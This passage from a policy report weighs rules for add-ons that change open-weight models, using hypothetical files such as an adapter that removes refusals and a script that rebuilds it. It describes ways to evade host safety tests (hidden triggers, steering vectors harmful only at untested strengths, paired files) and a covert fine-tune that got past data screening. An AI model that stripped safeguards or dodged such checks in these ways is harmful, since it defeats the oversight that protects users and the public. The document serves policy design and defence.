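D's maker would name the base model. That model's developer could then search for add-ons to its models, as the EU's Code of Practice encourages, and compare D's effects with the results of its worst-case tests. A host could check automatically that the file's matrices fit the stated model. The hash would let other hosts recognise exact copies of D.

The maker might even publish test results, because D's users want a low refusal rate. Honest figures would warn a business that had found D by accident and assumed it was an ordinary adapter, but they would also advertise the file to people who intend to misuse it.

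The maker would probably leave out the contact details or give a disposable address, and would describe the purpose as research, which may be true. An entry for known side effects would add little, because weaker refusals are the intended effect. The form should ask only for the general category of training data and leave the details for authorised investigators, since a precise description would help others reproduce D.

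A legal duty to complete the form could still help against D. Proving that someone left a field blank or lied about a test is much easier than proving a criminal purpose, and a host can remove an incomplete upload without deciding whether it is dangerous. But a maker willing to publish D anonymously is unlikely to fear a penalty for an incomplete or false form, and could move the file to a host that doesn't require one.

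### A database of modifications

Forms on separate websites disappear when their makers delete them. Hacker and Holweg propose a database that covers both general-purpose models and modifications to them. It would complement their plan for testing base and modified models together, because investigators could look up which versions existed and what each party had reported. An injured person could also find the records of an add-on that its maker had taken down.

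Checking every adapter by hand would take too much staff time. At ten minutes each, one official would need more than 30 years to check the roughly 340,000 adapters estimated to be on Hugging Face in October 2025, and new files would arrive far faster than that official could check them. Hosts would have to submit the entries automatically, and officials would examine only a sample or files that had caused complaints. Adapters that software generates on demand and then discards would overwhelm even an automatic system, so the database should record that software instead.

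Privacy is a harder problem. A public entry for file B could reveal which clients the firm works for or what kind of deal it is preparing. Requiring real names would discourage hobbyists from sharing harmless files and expose satirists to the people they mock. File C is the worst case, because a searchable entry naming the person it depicts would help people find the file. A public authority should not improve on the index of deepfake adapters that users built after Civitai's ban.

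A more limited database could avoid most of this. For private files such as B, the firm would submit only a hash and a date, and keep the full form. The hash reveals nothing about the contracts, but if someone later sued the firm, a court could order it to produce the form and the adapter, and check the adapter against the hash. The hash would have to cover the form too, or the firm could rewrite the test results after an accident. Entries for public files could openly list the base model, type of add-on and licence, with the maker's identity available only to investigators. Likeness adapters should have no public entry, though hosts could share the hashes of those they have removed.

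## Licensing, controlled access and limits on publication

After completing a disclosure form, the maker of file D is still free to publish the file. Under a licensing scheme, the maker would first need permission from a public authority or a private gatekeeper, such as a host or a phone company. This permission is separate from the copyright licence that comes with a model. No country appears to require such permission for add-ons in general. Gatekeepers have real control when they run the base model themselves. When anyone can download the weights, gatekeepers can make D harder to find but can't stop people from using it.

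### Three ways to assign the duties

Williams and colleagues describe three options for governments that want to reduce the risks of modified models. Governments can regulate downstream modifiers directly. They can instead make original developers guard against modification, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Or they can pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly.

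Only direct regulation lets an authority act against D's maker before anyone is hurt. But it covers a large and varied group, and compliance costs the smallest makers the most. Some would stop publishing, and others would ignore the rules because they expected no enforcement. Rules for original developers cover far fewer companies, though a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training that the rules forbid. Guidance is quick to issue and lets governments test a requirement before making it compulsory, but D's maker can ignore it.

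Williams and colleagues would combine these options, starting with guidance and regulating selected modifiers only if modified models still cause enough harm. In 2025 they found few verified cases of such harm and could not tell whether the deepfakes in news reports came from modified models. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai reduce that doubt. If evidence of harm is the standard, the case for regulating file C is already stronger than the case for regulating file D.

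### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

A good criterion would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and exempt people whose changes are harmless. Williams and colleagues compare 15 criteria, and none meets all of these requirements. The table applies six of them to the test files.

| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness | Test files selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Says little about risk | Perhaps B, if the firm is large |
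| Compute used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; people can stop just below the limit | None |
| Changes to safety features | Fairly good guide to some risks | Ignores how large the change is | D and E; B if it weakens refusals by accident |
| Type of training data | Targets particular dangers | Hard to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology | D and E, only if their data are of a listed type |
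| Gain in capability | Good guide to some risks | Measurable only after the change | Probably none |
| Compute used for the original model | Fair guide to risk | Ignores the change itself | All the add-ons for a large model, or none |

Williams and colleagues therefore combine several criteria. A modifier would have duties only if the original model is regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly changed its safeguards in a significant way, or have another reason to think the risk could now be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. These modifiers would register with an authority and then have to show that the risk is still acceptable or that they have contained it, for example by running the model only in a restricted environment.

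For file D, this amounts to a ban on open publication, because nobody can restrict the environment in which strangers run a downloaded file. File C is exempt if its base model is an ordinary image generator, which is likely, since no such regime covers those models. The word "knowingly" also gives the firm behind file B a reason not to test its adapter, because finding weaker refusals may create duties it would otherwise avoid. A standard based on what the firm should have known would remove that reason.

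### Lessons from medicines and aircraft

Other industries already regulate changes to approved products. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the EU and the UK, manufacturers can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but need approval for changes that could affect its safety or quality. Fitting new winglets to an aircraft requires a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the winglets and their effect on the whole aircraft.

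Both ideas would help with add-ons. The maker of an adapter could show equivalence if the adapted model passed the same safety tests as the base model. A certificate would apply to a particular combination of add-on, base model and strength, so the firm with the gas heaters could not rely on separate certificates for A and B.

Enforcement would be much harder than in aviation. Aircraft are few and expensive, and inspectors can find them at airports, while an adapter may run unseen on a home computer. Expert review could also cost far more than training the adapter, whereas certification is a small part of the cost of a new wing design.

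Williams and colleagues also draw on the EU's rules for chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Sellers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. These checks are closer to what a host could do, except that a buyer uses up a chemical, while someone who downloads a file can copy it without limit.

### Permission for add-ons to highly capable models

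A narrow scheme would require permission only for add-ons to models above a set level of capability, which someone would have to define. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill under which the US Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, but their developers would only have to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would go further. Commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and could suspend a company's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

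Neither bill appears to have passed, and neither seems to require permission for an add-on. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). But by September, Senate negotiators were discussing a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory and to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

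Requiring a license only for add-ons to models above a set capability level would exempt nearly all small makers, because most add-ons are for models well below the frontier. A hobbyist who made file A for a listed model would still have to apply, unless the rule covered only add-ons that weaken safeguards.

The scheme would apply to few cases. Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers if the original developer has shown that its model poses no unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A developer that cannot show this should not publish the weights, and without them outsiders can hardly make add-ons. The remaining cases are leaked models, models whose developers never did a worst-case test, and models that turned out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. Requiring permission is a useful backstop in these cases, but the base model is the larger problem.

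D's maker could evade the scheme by publishing anonymously or by releasing only file F. Claiming that D was for a smaller, exempt model would work less well, because a host can check whether the matrices fit that model.

### Tests triggered by measured behaviour

A host could instead run a short automatic test on every upload and hold back any add-on that changed the model's behaviour too much, whatever the file's size, type or training cost. An independent assessor would then examine the file more closely.

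The limit needs to be set carefully because serious faults are rare. In a hypothetical example, 1% of 10,000 uploads badly weaken a model's refusals, and the test detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful add-ons | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless add-ons | 495 | 9,405 |

About 94% of makers would notice nothing. But 495 of the 585 flagged files, or 85%, would be false alarms, and a person would have to examine each one more closely. If the host paid for this, a small maker would lose only a few days. If the maker had to pay, many would give up, including most of the 495 who had done nothing wrong.

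A policy might set the limit on how far a file can lower the refusal rate at ten percentage points. That would pass file B, which lowered the rate by 4.3 points in the example disclosure's test of 300 harmful requests, and still stop file D, which removes most refusals. A limit of two or three points would flag many harmless files, because chance alone produces a standard error of about 1.6 points in the measured difference.

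A determined maker could get around such a test with a hidden trigger, a steering vector that does damage only at a higher strength than the one tested, or two files that cause harm only together. Makers could also prepare for published test questions, but keeping the questions secret would make it hard for the maker of a wrongly flagged file to challenge the decision. File C would need a different test because it draws a face and has no refusals to measure.

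### Vetted access for researchers

A host that holds D back could still release it to people with a good reason to study it. Applicants would identify themselves and submit a research plan to a panel, which would decide. The panel should be independent of the model's developer, who might not welcome research into the model's faults. An established laboratory could apply easily, but a student without an institution would need someone to vouch for them, so the panel should judge the plan as well as the applicant's employer.

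One careless recipient can undo the whole arrangement. If each of n recipients leaks the file with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Letting researchers use the modified model on a controlled server is safer, because they can ask it questions and record its activations without receiving the file. But the server costs money, and some experiments require the weights.

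The American export order of June 2026, described earlier, shows how vetting can go wrong when a government improvises it. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption two weeks later covered organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

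Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out at the time that the government had not explained the order publicly. A senior export official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

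A vetting scheme for add-ons would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, because independent researchers, unlike large companies, could not negotiate their way through it in weeks.

### Approval by the platform that loads the add-on

Apple has run an approval scheme for adapters. Its version 26 operating systems include a small language model, and app developers could train LoRA adapters for it. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers had to request a permission called an entitlement to use an adapter in an app. They did not need one to train an adapter or test it locally.

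Apple placed controls on distributing an adapter to other people's devices, but not on private experiments. The requirements were moderate for a small developer. Training an adapter took a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with suitable chips, and between 100 and 1,000 examples for a basic task. Developers also had to join Apple's developer programme, which costs $99 a year.

The entitlement did not establish that an adapter was safe, since Apple's guide describes no separate review of each adapter and tells developers to evaluate safety themselves. Apple also advises developers to keep the adapter, which takes up about 160 MB, on a server outside the app. A dishonest developer could therefore get permission with a harmless adapter and supply a different one later. Apple would still know who the developer was and could remove the app, whereas a public hub has less power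 over an anonymous uploader.

Each adapter worked with only one version of Apple's model, so developers had to retrain it when the model changed. Old adapters stopped being useful as people updated their devices, so a dangerous one would have been usable for only a limited time. D, however, will work with its downloaded base model for as long as someone keeps a copy.

Apple then ended the scheme. In June 2026 a developer who already used adapters asked on Apple's forum, in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, for a toolkit that worked with the next operating system. Apple replied in two sentences, apologising that it no longer supported adapters as of version 27. The developer had no right to reasons or an appeal.

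Fine-tuning on the model company's servers gives the company even more control. The customer sends training data, and the company trains the model and runs the result. The company can check who the customer is, screen the data, test the finished model and withdraw access. Williams and colleagues mention a possible limit on the amount of training, such as 10% of the original compute. That limit would not restrict adapters, because the example adapter used less than a millionth of its base model's compute.

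Screening the training data isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it acted on harmful instructions. Harmless data can weaken safeguards too, so the company also has to test the fine-tuned model. Using such a service saves small customers from buying hardware, but they give up some privacy. The firm behind file B would have to hand over its confidential contracts. Anyone who objects to these controls can use an open-weight model instead. If a service lets customers download their adapters, it loses control of them once they are downloaded.

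### The case against restricting publication

In the United States, a rule requiring permission before publishing an add-on would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits file F, which consists of readable text and code, but it fits file D less well because people don't exchange ideas by reading millions of adapter weights.

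In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule about D's effect on a model could survive for the same reason. The rule's procedure would matter too, since in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it did not guarantee quick decisions and prompt review by a court. No court appears to have decided whether an adapter counts as speech.

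A permission scheme can also hinder research, an objection that does not depend on American law. Rao and colleagues relied on training data that another team had published. Such a scheme would have delayed their work, and might have stopped it if the reviewers had considered the data too dangerous.

File F also makes a ban on D easy to get around, because someone with F can produce D in about an hour on a rented chip for a few dollars. A ban that leaves F alone therefore stops only people who can't or won't run a script, but extending it to F would restrict instructions and data, where the free-speech objection is strongest. Whether to cover files like F is the hardest choice in designing any limit on publication. Leaving F alone seems better, because its users have to do most of the work themselves.

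National rules also apply only within a country's borders. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP got around American export controls by printing its source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. Today the maker of an add-on can upload it to a host in another country within minutes.

Permission schemes give power to whoever grants permission. Apple could end its adapter programme with a forum post, and payment companies forced Civitai to ban content depicting real people within days. A developer that controls modifications to its model can also favour its own products over its customers'.

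### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

Concern about concentrated power was central to the July 2026 industry letter defending open weights. The letter had 25 signatories at its launch, according to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026). The August version, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250, including Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Google and OpenAI.

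The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse" once a developer has released a model. But they oppose a ban, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also think outside researchers will find faults that a closed company would miss. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions, but they do not base their case on free speech.

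The letter concerns whole models, and its arguments apply unevenly to add-ons. Banning D would leave the base model open to every business the signatories have in mind. Research is a good reason to let some people have D, but not necessarily everyone. File C already meets the standard of demonstrated harm.

Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In Anthropic's published reply, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that such models are a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

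Amodei agrees with the signatories about access and competition but doubts that openness generally favours defenders. In biology, he argues, someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He would use tests to decide whether open models are riskier. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories sell the chips, servers and software used to run open ones.

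His compulsory tests, like the federal reviews discussed earlier, would account for D only if they included versions of the model without safeguards. He also argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Permission schemes for add-ons would not stop them either, because someone who wants D for a crime will not apply. He accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. That would be difficult to arrange for a few dozen large developers and unrealistic for every maker of an adapter.

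### Friction, hosts and narrow triggers

A restriction can be useful even if many people evade it. Suppose 10,000 people would download D from a large hub. After its removal, 15% find a copy elsewhere, 5% make their own from F and the rest give up. D has 2,000 users, 80% fewer than before. That reduction would be a great success against fraud or harassment. For a biological weapon, 2,000 is still far too many, so the protection has to come from the decision about the base model.

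Enforcement is also more practical than one might expect with so many makers, because most people find add-ons through a few large hosts. An authority could supervise those hosts without tracing individual hobbyists. This answers the objection about enforcement but strengthens the one about gatekeepers, since a handful of companies would decide what everyone else could easily find. Hosts should therefore have to publish their criteria, give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals.

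A narrow rule that applies only after a large measured drop in refusals would exempt nearly all small makers, which would resolve much of the complaint about them. It would help researchers less, because they sometimes need the files it restricts, so the rule should also give vetted researchers access.

The table compares the main options and assumes that the five language-model files have a regulated open-weight base model. The actual 70-billion-parameter test model would fall below most capability levels, so rules that depend on those levels would not apply.

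| Option | Would catch | Would miss | Would wrongly burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for selected modifiers (Williams and colleagues) | D and E, if the authority can find the maker | C and F | B, if the firm tests it and finds slightly weaker refusals |
| Duties for original developers only | The effects of D and E, in tests before release | C; the makers of D, E and F | A and B, if developers respond by closing their models |
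| Guidance and tort law | Nothing before harm occurs | C, D, E and F, if their makers ignore the guidance | None |
| Permission above a capability level | D and E | C and F | A and B, unless the rule also requires weakened safeguards |
| Host tests triggered by behaviour | D and E, on hosts that run the tests | C, without a separate test for faces; F | A, if the test gives a false alarm; B is never uploaded |
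| Vetted access | D and E, by limiting who receives them | F, and any leaked copy of D or E | Independent researchers who need D |
| Approval by the platform that runs the model | C and D, on that platform, if it tests each file | Every file that people run on their own machines | A and B, which would depend on one company's permission |
| Ban on publishing anything made to weaken safeguards | D, E and F, on hosts that obey it | C; copies on hosts abroad | Researchers who publish D or F so that others can check their work |
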